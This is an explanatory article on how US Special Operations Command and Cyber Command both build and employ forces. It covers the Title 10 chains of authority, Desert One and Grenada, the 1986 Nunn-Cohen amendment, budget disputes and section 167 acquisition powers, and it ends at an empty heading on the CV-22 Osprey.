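# Special Operations Command and Cyber Command: military commands that both build and employ their forces

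## What is the difference between building military forces and employing them?

In the United States, the military services, such as the Army and the Navy, recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. The combatant commands, which are joint headquarters such as US European Command, take forces from several services and direct them in operations. The services are force providers, and the combatant commands are force employers. The provider-employer split is the rule that these two roles belong to different organizations.

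In most of the US military, the services build forces and the combatant commands employ them. Two combatant commands do both: US Special Operations Command, whose forces include Army Special Forces and Navy SEALs, and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. They employ forces as any combatant command does, but Congress has also given them powers over money, training and equipment that normally belong to a service.

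### One brigade, from Fort Hood to Poland

The 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division is a tank unit based at Fort Hood, Texas. The Army recruits and trains its soldiers, provides their equipment, posts them to Fort Hood and decides on their promotions. The legal basis is section 7013 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. In that section, Congress makes the Secretary of the Army, the department's civilian head, responsible for functions that include recruiting, organizing, supplying, equipping and training. The Pentagon's shorthand for these functions is "organize, train and equip".

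In July 2020 the Greywolf brigade became the first unit to receive a new version of the Abrams tank, the M1A2C. The Army had not fielded a new tank in about 16 years, a battalion commander said in *GREYWOLF Brigade First to Receive New Abrams Tanks* (Franklin, 2020), and the crews needed some weeks to learn to use it before live-fire gunnery. Five years later the brigade was preparing to deploy to Europe. *Greywolf Cases its Colors for Upcoming Deployment* (Dumas, 2025) describes a year of gunnery, live fire and rotations to the National Training Center, the Army's large exercise ground in California. On August 28, 2025, the soldiers folded the brigade's flag into its sleeve, a ceremony that marks a unit's departure.

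Up to this point the Army had been building the brigade. Its employment began on October 3 in Zagan, Poland, where Greywolf took over from a brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, Olsen (2025) reported in *Raider Brigade relinquishes authority to Greywolf Brigade*. Its mission was to deter an attack on NATO's eastern members and to train with their armies. The mission belonged to European Command, but the Army still paid the soldiers and supplied the spare parts. The brigade was home by early June 2026, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

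What happened to the next brigade shows who decides. The 2nd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the same division was due to replace Greywolf. On May 1 it had cased its colors, sent an advance team and shipped its equipment, Air Force Times (2026) reported, and then an order came to halt. Angry members of the House Armed Services Committee asked the Army's leaders for an explanation. The decision wasn't the Army's, answered General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff. In the account of the hearing in Defense One's *HASC leader threatens Pentagon with ‘pain’ over canceled Europe deployment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the head of European Command, General Alexus Grynkewich, to reduce his forces, and LaNeve had worked with Grynkewich on which unit to drop. The Army's top general had prepared more than 4,000 soldiers for a mission and had a say in the choice of unit,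 but no power to send them. (Poland's defense minister announced in July that the rotations would resume. US officials did not confirm it to Slayton (2026), in *US troops could restart Poland deployments in the ‘coming weeks’*.)

### The two chains of authority

A brigade in Greywolf's position reports through two chains of authority at once. Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Combatant Commands*, 2024), the operational chain, which carries missions, runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the commander of the combatant command, and includes no service chief. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officer, may pass messages along this chain and oversee the commands on the Secretary's behalf, but has no command authority under section 163.

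The administrative chain provides people, money and equipment. It runs from the same President and Secretary of Defense to the secretary of one of the three military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force), then down through the service to the unit. Under section 165, the department's secretary remains responsible for the "administration and support" of forces even after assigning them to a combatant command.

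Both chains go back to a 1958 law, passed after President Eisenhower declared separate land, sea and air warfare "gone forever" in his *Special Message to the Congress on Reorganization of the Defense Establishment* (1958). The law took the services out of the operational chain of command and left them to organize, train and equip forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols*.

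Combatant commanders' present powers come from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of October 1, 1986. The commanders had formally held operational control since 1958, but much of it had little effect in practice. Each service supplied its own units directly, bypassing the commander, so "the parent service has all the carrots", as Smith (1993) wrote in *A Budget for the CINCs*. (CINC, for commander in chief, was then the title of a combatant commander.) Section 164, introduced by the Act, gives commanders much firmer control of their assigned forces. They may give binding direction on operations, joint training and logistics, organize and employ the forces as they see fit, and suspend officers. They must normally agree to the appointment of any commander directly under them. Their authority also covers support functions, including control of equipment, as far as the mission requires.

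All of this applies to forces that a command already has. The Secretary of Defense decides which forces those are, and only the Secretary can authorize a transfer from one command to another. Under the 1986 text, the departments were to assign "all forces", with exceptions. Since a December 2016 amendment, they assign only "specified forces", and forces the Secretary has not assigned stay with their department.

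Building and employing forces can overlap within a service. In December 2025 the Army merged Army Forces Command, the headquarters that readied its US-based units, with Army North and Army South, which serve two combatant commands, to form Western Hemisphere Command (Sampson, 2025, *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure*). One headquarters now does work in both chains, though the governing law has not changed.

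### Reasons for the split

People who defend the split usually argue that it leaves commanders free to concentrate on operations and the services free to plan for the long term. They add that no single officer should control both the means of war and the decision to use them. Congress mostly had other concerns when it designed the system.

In 1986 Congress thought combatant commanders were too weak. GAO, the congressional audit office, traced the relevant part of the Act to complaints that the Joint Chiefs worked as a committee and could not give useful, timely advice, and that the commanders lacked the authority and influence to carry out their missions. The Act's statement of policy, which Smith quotes, places "clear responsibility" on the commanders and promises them matching authority. It also includes the aim of using defense resources more efficiently. The aims he quotes do not include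 shielding commanders from budget work, and Section 166 of the Act, discussed below, moved toward giving them budgets of a sort. The idea that the Act sharpened the services' focus appears in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-316*, a look back at the Act some thirty years later.

Lawmakers did express an older worry about concentrated power. In 1958, Congress stated that it wanted unified direction under civilian control, and it ruled out both merging the services and putting a single chief of staff over all of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *American Chieftains* (2002) connects the early resistance to reorganization with fear of a "man on horseback", a general strong enough to threaten elected government. But that fear was about one officer over the entire military. The 1958 statement doesn't address the much smaller question of whether the commander for one kind of warfare may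 also buy the equipment for it.

Bargaining also helped keep the services separate. Locher (2001), a former Senate Armed Services Committee staff member, writes in *Has Goldwater-Nichols Worked* that Congress settled the Army and Navy's quarrel after the Second World War largely on the Navy's terms, which protected the independence of the Navy and Marine Corps more than they served modern warfare. On this account, the theory of why separate services are healthy came after the decision to keep them separate.

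Smith's paper sets out the theory in full. Smith, an Air Force lieutenant colonel at the National Defense University, asked commanders, Pentagon officials and staff officers whether combatant commanders should have their own budgets. "Keep Title 10 and warfighters separate," one service chief told him. The argument of principle was that separation provides checks and balances, because when one organization wants equipment and another has to pay for it, somebody examines the request. If commanders funded their own requirements, it would be "the wolves guarding the sheep". The practical argument was that budgeting would distract commanders from war plans. It occupies a vast staff at every service headquarters, and a commander who took it on would need a similar staff. Another senior officer said commanders should deal with the present and leave future requirements to the services. Smith added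 that dividing a fixed defense budget into many shares leaves each too small to develop anything large.

These opinions come from people inside the system, and a service chief who wants budgets to stay with the services is not a neutral witness. But two of the combatant commanders were adamant that budgets would distract them, and their testimony is harder to dismiss because they were turning down money and influence. Special Operations Command was the only command with its own budget that Smith could use for comparison, and he thought it was too early to judge.

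### How money reaches a unit

When the Army decides that it wants a new version of Greywolf's tanks, it writes the cost into its program, a spending plan that covers several years. The Secretary of Defense's staff reviews the program alongside those of the other services, and the President sends the combined budget to Congress. Congress appropriates the money to the Army. Army contracting officers sign the contract with the manufacturer, and the Army chooses which brigade gets the first tanks. European Command, which may one day send those tanks to Poland, does not approve any of these steps.

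The review in the middle dates from the early 1960s, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set up a formal system for weighing the services' proposals against national aims. Before him, Smith writes, a Secretary was "little more than a referee" while the services competed for shares under a fixed ceiling. McNamara's system also sorts the budget by purpose, into categories called major force programs. The one for airlift and sealift, for example, combines Air Force transport planes and Navy cargo ships, so officials can see what the country spends on moving forces across all the services. There were ten such programs at first and eleven when Smith wrote. A major force program is ordinarily a way of counting money and gives nobody the right to spend it, but the eleventh, for special operations, became an important exception.

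Combatant commanders can request what they need, but they have no power to decide whether they get it. Since 1984 they have sent the Secretary lists of their most urgent needs, and the rules of that year required each service to explain in an annex to its program how it would meet them. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs also speaks for the commanders in budget debates. Section 164 makes a commander directly responsible to the Secretary for the command's preparedness, but its list of command functions includes no power to recruit, develop a weapon or write a service's budget. A commander who finds his or her authority over assigned forces insufficient must "promptly inform" the Secretary.

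Section 166 requires the Secretary to include a separate budget proposal for each combatant command in the annual defense budget, but the Secretary chooses what goes into the proposal. The listed activities are joint exercises, force training, contingencies and selected operations, and do not include buying tanks or ships. Admiral William Crowe opposed even this limited provision once he was Chairman, although he had testified as commander in the Pacific that commanders needed more authority. By 1993 the Department of Defense had still not put the section into effect.

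Section 166a adds a small fund for needs that come up during the year. The Chairman controls it, and commanders apply to him. Across all the commands, no more than $25 million of it a year may go to items that cost over $300,000 each, which is a small sum for buying major weapons, since a single Abrams tank costs millions.

A dispute over a small transport plane, the C-27, shows how this works when a commander and a service disagree. Smith watched it from the Air Force's side. In 1985 the head of Southern Command, responsible for Latin America, established a need for ten light aircraft. Many of the region's airstrips were too short for the larger C-130, and the altitudes and distances ruled out helicopters. The services did nothing. In 1990 Congress authorized and funded the planes, and in 1992 the Air Force, under pressure, found money to operate six. Smith sat on the team that had to cut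 about $500 million from the Air Force's transport programs, and he admits that it was reluctant to cut its own projects to pay for another commander's planes. Southern Command's chief went to the Secretary of Defense. A new study found a need for sixteen aircraft, and the Air Force paid for the original ten.

The commander needed about seven years, and the support of Congress and the Secretary, to get ten small planes, and Smith suspected that the political urgency of the drug war had helped. His conclusion that "the system worked" is therefore generous, although a source on the Joint Staff told him that commanders had been winning 80 to 85 percent of such disputes. The episode fits a broader difference he describes between services, which prefer new weapons, and commanders, who want stocks and spare parts for the forces they have. For example, the Air Force had given chemical protective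 suits low priority for years, and in 1990, as US forces gathered for war with Iraq, it had to scramble to find them for its aircrews.

Congress has made exceptions to this arrangement by giving particular commands their own sections in Title 10. One section, which gave acquisition authority to the command in charge of joint warfighting experiments, was in the law from 2003 to 2018. The two that remain are section 167, for Special Operations Command, which Congress added through the Nunn-Cohen amendment within weeks of Goldwater-Nichols, and section 167b, for Cyber Command, which it added in December 2016.

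## Why did Congress give special operations forces their own command and budget?

Congress gave special operations forces their own command because the military services had sent them on missions without a permanent headquarters to prepare and lead them. It also gave them their own budget because the services kept moving special operations money to other programs. The command opened in April 1987 but did not control all of its money until October 1991.

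Special operations are small, risky and often secret missions, such as rescuing hostages or raiding a target deep in hostile territory. In 1980 the Army, Navy and Air Force each had units for this work, and no single headquarters was responsible for all of them.

### Desert One

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formed a task force to plan a rescue. On the evening of April 24, 1980, eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier Nimitz to fly nearly 600 nautical miles, low and in the dark, to Desert One, a refueling site in the Iranian desert. Transport planes carried the rescue troops there by another route.

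The planners had decided they needed at least six working helicopters at Desert One. One crew landed and abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor blade failure. Another lost critical instruments in a dust cloud and turned back. A third helicopter reached the site with a hydraulic fault that nobody could repair in time. With five helicopters left, the commanders called off the mission, and President Carter agreed. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of the refueling planes, and eight men died in the fire.

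The Joint Chiefs asked six senior officers, led by the retired admiral James Holloway, to review the mission. The unclassified version of their findings, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), named two direct causes, unexpectedly many helicopter failures and poor visibility, and concluded that no single decision had doomed the operation. Its broader criticism was of the "ad hoc" organization. The Joint Chiefs had started from nothing and had to create a staff, write a plan, choose units and train them. The first combined training, in December, went so badly that the task force replaced nine helicopter pilots. The force was not realistically ready until the end of March, almost five months after the embassy fell. It never held a full dress rehearsal, which the group thought would have exposed weaknesses in the lower levels of command.

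The group recommended a permanent counterterrorist task force, with its own staff and some assigned forces, and an advisory panel of senior officers. The Department of Defense set up both that fall. In *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, Odom was harsher, telling the President's national security adviser that the evidence led to "devastating conclusions" about the Joint Chiefs' fitness to plan and conduct such operations.

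Neither of the group's recommendations concerned budgets. The group found that outside resources had supported the task force adequately and were "not a limiting factor". Desert One is therefore good evidence for a standing joint organization but weak evidence for a separate budget.

### Aircraft, money and careers

The argument for a separate budget came from how the services treated special operations units before and after the rescue attempt. Between 1969 and 1974 the Army deactivated four of its seven active Special Forces groups, known as Green Berets. The Air Force cut its special operations aircraft by 95 percent and sent most of them to a storage yard in Arizona. Both figures come from General James Lindsay, the command's first head, as quoted in *The Impact of Congressional Legislation on United States Special Operations Capability* (Tomhave, 1989). Representative Dan Daniel, a Virginia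 Democrat, gave the same 95 percent figure for the fall in all special operations funding. That is hard to reconcile with the Army keeping three of its seven groups, so the aircraft figure is probably more reliable.

Boykin (1991), in *Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict Legislation*, drew on interviews with people who had worked on the law. He describes a general feeling among Air Force crews that special operations did not help a career. He also describes the case of Ted Lunger, who served with distinction as a Special Forces officer in Vietnam and then returned to the artillery, his parent branch. The Army told Lunger that he might not be promoted because he had held too few artillery posts. He left, joined the staff of the House Armed Services Committee and became one of the most stubborn advocates of reform. Boykin gives no promotion rates from the period, so it is hard to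 tell how common such cases were.

Special operations funding was already recovering when Congress acted. It rose from $441 million in fiscal 1981 to a requested $1.6 billion in fiscal 1987, according to Sloan (1989), an Army lieutenant colonel who studied whether the new command should buy its own equipment. The Army had added helicopter units for special operations, and the Air Force had improved its special operations planes, though it had not bought more of them. The shortage of money had been worse in the 1970s. In the 1980s, lawmakers were angry that money they had approved for particular special operations projects kept going elsewhere.

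The Army had been trying for years to develop a reliable long-range communications system for Special Forces. In 1982 General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff and an advocate of these units, agreed to put $5 million into it. Noel Koch, a senior civilian in the Secretary of Defense's office, promised to match the sum. Less than ten days later, a member of the Army staff told Koch that the Army's share had gone to something else. Boykin concludes that this happened without Meyer's knowledge. Koch wrote to the office of the Secretary of the Army, and the money was restored. Since the project had temporarily lost its Army funding even with the chief of staff's support, less sympathetic leaders were unlikely to protect such projects for long.

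The larger dispute concerned the MC-130 Combat Talon, a transport plane adapted to carry troops over long distances into hostile territory. The Air Force had established in 1979 that it needed more of them. Koch pointed out that war plans called for five times as many as the Air Force had. Congress repeatedly authorized money for new Talons, but Boykin writes that the Air Force used it for something else every year. The Military Airlift Command, which ran the Air Force's transport fleet, ranked the new Talon 50th, then 61st, then 65th among its priorities in successive five-year plans.

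Congress tried giving the Defense Department more specific orders. Its defense act of November 1985, Public Law 99-145, included a section on adequate airlift for special operations forces. In August 1986, Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told the Senate that such orders had achieved little. Congress had required the department to put special operations aircraft in its five-year plan and had held up other aircraft programs until it did, but the department then removed the special operations aircraft from the plan.

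Koch said that each service first funded its traditional core, such as fighters for the Air Force, and left everything else to compete for the remaining money. A general who expected a war with the Soviet Union in Europe could defend those priorities. But members of Congress such as Daniel and Senator William Cohen, a Maine Republican, expected terrorism and guerrilla wars to be much more likely.

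### Grenada

In October 1983 US forces invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada to rescue American medical students and restore order. According to *Congress Wades into Special Operations*, Army officer Koren's 1988 account of the law, planners first conceived the invasion as a special operation. As regular Army and Marine units joined, the plan changed to suit them, and commanders limited special operations troops' use of their main strengths, such as fighting at night. Delta Force, the Army's counterterrorist unit, reportedly failed in its mission and took casualties. The helicopters supporting the special operations units suffered heavy losses in the first assault. On the second day Army Rangers had to rescue a large group of students whose location nobody had known before the invasion.

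Much of this comes from press reports, and the record was not all bad. Tomhave cites a count in which eight of ten strictly special operations missions on Grenada succeeded. Major General Richard Scholtes, who had led the special operations task force there, made a stronger criticism, which was aimed at the commanders who used these troops. He told senators in 1986 that conventional planners had deprived his forces of their unique capabilities and that many had died or been wounded as a result. Most of his testimony was classified, so its public reputation rests largely on how the senators who heard it reacted. Nunn called it "profoundly disturbing to say the least".

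Other failures added to the pressure. In the same month as the Grenada invasion, a bomb killed 241 US servicemen at the Marine barracks in Beirut. Koch, who had left the Pentagon by 1986, wrote to members of Congress that he had tried for months to brief the service chiefs on the danger of large bombs but never got the chance. He claimed that a briefing might have prevented the attack, which is impossible to test. In October 1985, Palestinian hijackers seized the cruise ship Achille Lauro, and Navy SEALs reportedly arrived late because their transport aircraft kept breaking down. By then an American hostage was dead. More money for aircraft might have prevented this failure, unlike the one at Desert One.

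### The rival plans of 1986

The first attempts at reform came from inside the Pentagon. Meyer proposed a joint command for special operations in the early 1980s, but by most accounts the Air Force and Navy blocked it. He then put the Army's special operations units under one headquarters in 1982. In January 1984 the Defense Department opened a Joint Special Operations Agency, which advised the Joint Chiefs but commanded no troops. Its first director was a general from the Marine Corps, which had no special operations units at the time.

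Daniel, who chaired the House subcommittee on military readiness, wanted a far more radical change. In August 1985 he published an article arguing that special operations forces should become a separate service. Lunger had written it with Lynn Rylander, Koch's deputy at the Pentagon. To start a debate, the two men wrote six articles, three for radical change and three against, and then found public figures to sign them. Two Pentagon officials, including Koch, put their names to the case against. The published debate of 1985 is therefore poor evidence of what its signatories thought.

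By June 1986 Daniel had settled on a National Special Operations Agency. Its civilian director would report directly to the Secretary of Defense, and the director's deputy, a general or admiral, would command the forces. This would take the Joint Chiefs out of decisions about special operations budgets, which Lunger said was the real purpose.

Cohen and Nunn had introduced a milder bill in May. They proposed a unified combatant command under a four-star general or admiral, which would fit into the existing military structure rather than stand outside it like Daniel's agency. They also wanted a new assistant secretary of defense to supervise the field and a board at the National Security Council to coordinate policy on small wars.

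The Pentagon made its own offer in July. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the House subcommittee that the department could have a new Special Operations Force Command running in about six months. A three-star officer would lead it and report to the Secretary through the Joint Chiefs, and there would be no new assistant secretary. Congress objected to the rank in particular. Cohen later explained in an article from US Special Operations Command (USSOCOM) that the command's head had to deal with four-star counterparts and needed a higher profile "to get the money, the appropriations and the authority".

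Crowe agreed that special operations needed reform but thought the department should design it. Richard Armitage, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that Daniel's civilian-led agency would split the chain of command, because "command and control is a military function". He also warned that a binding law would isolate special operations forces from the rest of the military. President Reagan had asked Congress in April not to reduce his flexibility in organizing the armed forces. On October 1, his national security adviser, John Poindexter, wrote that the legislation might unconstitutionally limit the President's powers as commander in chief.

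Armitage's point about the chain of command was persuasive, and many senators shared his concern, including Nunn, who was "very dubious" about an agency separate from the command structure. The constitutional objection was weaker. Members of Congress replied that Congress had created both the National Security Council and the system of unified commands by law, and could therefore refine them by law. The administration did not pursue the matter.

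Congress still had to decide whether to trust the Pentagon to reform itself. Sloan thinks the department was making real but slow progress, and notes that Congress never described the force it wanted. Lawmakers argued that progress depended on who was in office. Special operations had boomed under President Kennedy and collapsed after Vietnam, and they saw nothing to prevent another collapse after Reagan. Retired Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who had served on Holloway's group, at first believed that pressure from Congress would be enough, but by the summer of 1986 he was telling the committees that only a binding law would work.

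Cohen was still undecided on the morning of August 5. He told staff members that he would offer his proposal as a "sense of the Senate", a statement of opinion that the Pentagon could ignore. Some people attributed this to an offer from Admiral Crowe, who was now reportedly willing to give the new commander a fourth star. Scholtes then testified, and Cohen was so struck that he took the general to meet senators who had missed the hearing. The next day Cohen introduced his proposal as binding law. He told the Senate that unless Congress made the change mandatory, "the job will not get done". Koren believes that the Pentagon might have faced only a nonbinding resolution if it had made a serious offer earlier.

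### A commander with a checkbook

Each chamber passed its own version, and negotiators met in September to combine the two. Senate staff members argued that Daniel's agency would contradict the nearly complete Goldwater-Nichols Act, which strengthened the combatant commanders. Wilson, whom Daniel had brought in as a consultant, quickly agreed, and then Lunger did too. The House gave up the agency but insisted in return on Major Force Program 11, the budget category for special operations. Daniel wanted a "CINC with a checkbook", a combatant commander who could pay for what his forces needed.

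Supporters of a separate budget had good reason to think that a command without money would fail. Meyer had given an order, Congress had passed appropriations, and officials in the Secretary of Defense's office had given Congress assurances, but the service staffs had undone all of these because they handled the money afterwards. A four-star commander with no budget could have joined the discussion but would have had the same difficulty getting results. Southern Command's chief was in that position in 1986, early in a seven-year wait for ten light transport planes.

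Special operations projects were also easy for a service to cut because they were small, and senior officials rarely noticed them. According to a 1986 article that Tomhave quotes, special operations took about 0.3 percent of the defense budget. Inside Major Force Program 11, a new Talon would compete for money only with other special operations projects.

In a 1985 article, Daniel had been more pessimistic, predicting that no authority over special operations, "budgetary or otherwise", would stop service staffs from making mischief as long as these forces stayed outside the services' core interests. By that reasoning the compromise was second best, and Lunger still privately preferred the agency. Some critics thought Congress had given the commander too much. Tomhave, an Air Force officer, objected that training and equipping forces had belonged to the military departments since 1947 and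 that the law might set "the wrong precedent". Sloan describes the argument that a unified command and an assistant secretary would have been enough, without the power to buy equipment.

Sources disagree about when the amendment became law because Congress enacted it three times. Notes in the U.S. Code show that identical text appeared in appropriations acts of October 18 and October 30, 1986. The same text then appeared in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1987* (1986), which became law on November 14. People usually mean the November act when they refer to the Nunn-Cohen amendment. Congress later declared October 18 the official date of enactment for all three, which is probably why the command's official history, USSOCOM (2007), gives October.

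### The fight over implementation

Reagan approved the new command on April 13, 1987, and the Department of Defense activated it on April 16. To staff and house it, the department closed Readiness Command in Tampa, Florida, and transferred its buildings, positions and commander, General Lindsay. Congress had expected a headquarters in Washington, near the people who decide budgets. Boykin concedes that the department had sound economic reasons for choosing Tampa, but some lawmakers called the choice "malicious implementation".

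The services disagreed over which forces the command should have. The Navy argued that its SEAL units belonged to the Atlantic and Pacific fleets. Lindsay replied that the law gave him the units because they were based in the United States. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ruled for Lindsay in October 1987, and his successor, Frank Carlucci, refused the Navy's request to reverse the decision.

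The Air Force had a better argument for keeping 24 transport planes that the command wanted for special operations, because their main wartime job was to move the rest of the military. The crews were also hard to replace, since training an aircraft commander for this kind of flying took about 50 months. Tomhave, who describes the dispute, notes that the law clearly covered special operations units but had no provision for planes that only sometimes supported them.

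The longest dispute was over Major Force Program 11, a new budget category. In February 1987 the Secretary of Defense's office told the services to move the direct costs of special operations into it. *Providing Resources for Special Operations Forces* (Giles, Altizer and Parker, 1989), a study for the Pentagon, illustrates the rule. The new program would pay for a better helicopter if special operations forces needed one, but if the Army replaced all its pistols, the Army's budget would cover those for its special operations troops.

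Sorting costs this way left the services planning and spending the money as before. In March 1987 Daniel and two House colleagues, Earl Hutto and John Kasich, complained to Weinberger that the program was "conspicuous in its absence" from the department's report on the reorganization. They wrote that they had wanted the program as a means to uncover "fiscal deceit and trickery".

The law's wording helped the services. It ordered the Secretary to create the program and gave the new assistant secretary overall supervision of the budget proposals, with the commander's "advice and assistance", but left unclear who would write the proposals. The assistant secretary's post also had no permanent holder for about 18 months.

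In November 1987 House and Senate negotiators said that the department had made "insufficient progress" and were particularly concerned about the purchase of special equipment. Congress responded with section 1211 of *Public Law 100-180* (1987), which took effect on December 4 and gave the commander the powers of a "head of an agency" under procurement law, which the secretaries of the military departments normally hold. This removed legal obstacles that had forced him to rely on other parts of the department to buy equipment. Congress also required him to have an inspector general, whose staff would audit the command's purchases and contracts. The same act temporarily gave the assistant secretary's duties to the Secretary of the Army, John Marsh.

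The commander now had authority to buy equipment, but the services still planned and managed the funds. The remaining dispute was whether the command should write its own multi-year spending plan, known as a Program Objective Memorandum, as the services did. Some defense officials held that a combatant command should not write one, and even an adviser in Marsh's office thought it unnecessary and probably against the command's interests. Lindsay wanted to write his own because otherwise the services would continue to decide what special operations needed.

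Congress settled the question of budget authority in September 1988, when Section 712 of the next defense authorization act made the commander responsible for preparing program recommendations and budget proposals and submitting them to the Secretary of Defense. Nunn told the Senate that the law's sponsors had always intended the commander to have "sole responsibility" for the spending plan. Cohen set the fiscal 1992 budget as the deadline. On January 24, 1989, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Taft, who had opposed the original amendment, signed the memorandum that gave the commander authority over Major Force Program 11.

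The transfer still took more than two years. Giles and colleagues found that the services had put too little money for future years into the program, and they estimated a shortfall of $1.3 billion through fiscal 1997. The figure is approximate because they relied on interviews and had no access to the department's budget data. The command had completed its first spending plan in 1988, but submitted it through the Air Force. It took control of selected programs in October 1990 and of the whole budget in October 1991. According to USSOCOM, 1991 was also the first year the command based a plan on its own analysis of what its missions required. Earlier plans had repackaged requirements that the services had written.

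The command's staff was small for the job. Each service had a large organization of budget specialists and a team to deal with Congress, while the command had one Army officer to deal with Congress. Opponents of budgets for combatant commanders had long warned that the work would need a staff like a service's, and the command's early experience supports them. The separate budget also had an unexpected drawback. Before 1987, when a special operations project ran short of money, the people in charge of it could search the services for unspent funds. Boykin heard that outside money rarely came once special operations had its own program.

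The command was only partly independent of the services, which still recruited its troops, gave them their initial training and provided many kinds of support. It had to negotiate the terms with each service. In March 1990, 10 of the 29 agreements it considered essential were unfinished, according to GAO's *Special Operations Command* (1992). The list then grew to 37, and the command had completed 26 of them by December 1991. Boykin reported in April 1991 that the Air Force had modified its existing Talons but had not added any to the fleet.

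## What can Special Operations Command buy, and who commands its missions?

Special Operations Command can develop and buy the equipment, supplies and services that only special operations forces need. The military services pay for special operations personnel and for the equipment they share with other troops. The combatant commander for a region normally directs special operations missions there. Special Operations Command takes charge only if the President or the Secretary of Defense orders it to.

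These rules are in section 167 of Title 10, which dates from the Nunn-Cohen amendment of 1986. In 1988 Congress rewrote the subsection on the commander's authority to add the budget powers. Later amendments added details and strengthened civilian supervision.

### Section 167, clause by clause

Section 167 in the U.S. Code, *Unified combatant command for special operations forces*, opens with the command's "principal function": "to prepare special operations forces to carry out assigned missions", which could also describe the job of a military service.

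Unless the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise, all active and reserve special operations forces stationed in the United States belong to the command, which is how it got the Navy's SEALs. Congress defined special operations forces by referring to two sets of military planning documents from the mid-1980s, and it let the Secretary add or remove units. It also listed nine kinds of special operations activity, including direct action (raids and similar short attacks), counterterrorism, helping foreign governments fight insurgents, and humanitarian assistance.

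The commander, who must be a four-star general or admiral, prepares the budget proposal for special operations forces and submits it to the Secretary. The proposal covers the development and purchase of special operations equipment, as well as the exercises and training that section 166 allows for any combatant command. Once Congress appropriates the money, the commander has "authority, direction, and control" over how the command spends it.

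The head of Special Operations Command controls spending on special equipment even for special operations units that the Secretary has assigned to another command, such as European Command. The Secretary can extend this control to the units' other expenses.

Other combatant commanders who want a new radio have to ask a service for it. The head of Special Operations Command can "validate" the requirement, or officially accept that the need exists. The same officer then ranks it against other needs, puts it in the budget and buys the radio, as long as only special operations forces need it. Smith's sources worried about this arrangement because the command approves its own requests. Congress did impose some checks, including an internal inspector general and, since 2016, a civilian assistant secretary of defense with authority over most of these functions.

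The commander also trains the assigned forces, runs specialized courses, and develops doctrine and tactics. The commander must ensure that forces assigned to the command are ready for combat, but need only monitor the preparedness of special operations forces assigned to other combatant commands.

Section 167 explicitly does not authorize the command to conduct any activity that would require notice to the congressional intelligence committees if carried out as an intelligence activity. The command would need another legal basis for such an activity.

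### The commander as head of an agency

The commander has held "head of an agency" powers since 1987. These powers cover most purchasing functions, and the commander can delegate them. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) notes that the commander is unusual in holding them as a serving military officer, since the service secretaries who hold the same powers are civilians.

The commander has delegated the work to an acquisition executive, according to USSOCOM's *Acquisition Authority*, a short statement of the command's powers. Congress wrote this post into section 167 in 2008. The executive negotiates agreements with the military departments and supervises purchases of special operations equipment, even when a service buys it on the command's behalf. The executive also represents the command as a customer when a service buys something the command will use too. In 2013 Congress made the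 executive responsible for "rapidly delivering" what the forces need.

The command has more than 80 unclassified acquisition programs, most of them small by Pentagon standards. When GAO reviewed them, the command managed five programs in the second-highest cost category and none in the highest. The acquisition executive oversees fewer than a tenth of the programs and delegates the rest to eight program executive officers or their subordinates. Some of the acquisition staff work at the headquarters in Tampa. Others work in the services' purchasing organizations, such as the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, but use the command's money and follow its policies.

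The Congressional Research Service's *United States Special Operations Command Acquisition Authorities* (2018) found that, contrary to common belief, the command followed the same federal contracting regulations as the services. The same cost thresholds also determined how much oversight a program received.

In some respects the commander had less power than a service secretary. Congress had recently given the secretaries, but not the commander, special authority to transfer money so that successful prototypes could go into production sooner. It then asked the Secretary of Defense to report on whether the commander should have the authorities that only the military departments held.

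### The special operations-peculiar test

The main limit on what the command can buy is that it must be "special operations-peculiar", a phrase used throughout section 167. GAO describes this as covering equipment, materials, supplies and services that special operations forces require and "for which there is no service-common requirement". If a service also needs an item for its ordinary forces, the item doesn't qualify, even if it is advanced, secret or carried by a Green Beret.

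The Army provides ammunition for the M4 rifle because regular soldiers use the M4 too, and the Air Force provides C-130 transport planes for the same reason. But Special Operations Command can pay to turn a C-130 into an AC-130J gunship by adding weapons and navigation systems that the ordinary transport fleet doesn't need. Most of the command's large aircraft are common airframes with special equipment added.

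The command occasionally buys a whole aircraft. The OA-1K Skyraider II is a small propeller plane that watches over isolated special operations teams and can attack targets near them. The Department of Defense (2026) lists 17 delivered by March 2026 and asks for two more in its weapons budget for fiscal 2027. The $61.9 million request includes development, spares and a training simulator.

Under this definition, an item can stop being special operations-peculiar without changing. If the Army decided that all its infantry needed a radio that the command had developed for Special Forces, the requirement for the radio would become service-common, and in principle the Army should start paying for it. A service that is short of money therefore has a reason to call an item peculiar, so that the command will pay for it, and the command has the opposite incentive.

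Section 167 doesn't name anyone to settle such arguments, but the command and the services try to settle them in advance. The command has a general memorandum of agreement with each service and a separate one for each program, which sets out who is responsible for what.

If they can't agree, the dispute has to go to someone with authority over both. A purchasing dispute can go to the Defense Acquisition Executive, the department's senior acquisition official, because Congress made the command's acquisition executive subordinate to that person. The Secretary of Defense ranks above them, controls the command's use of its purchasing powers, and outranks the service secretaries. Defense Secretary Weinberger settled the quarrel over the SEALs this way in 1987, though that dispute was about people rather than equipment.

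In 1994, Congress set a procedure for funding reserve units. The commander and the service secretaries must consult each other about the funding. If they disagree, whoever submits the budget proposal must attach the other side's views, so the Secretary of Defense at least learns about the disagreement. Section 167 has no similar procedure for disagreements over whether a piece of equipment is special operations-peculiar.

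### An example: the CV-22 Osprey

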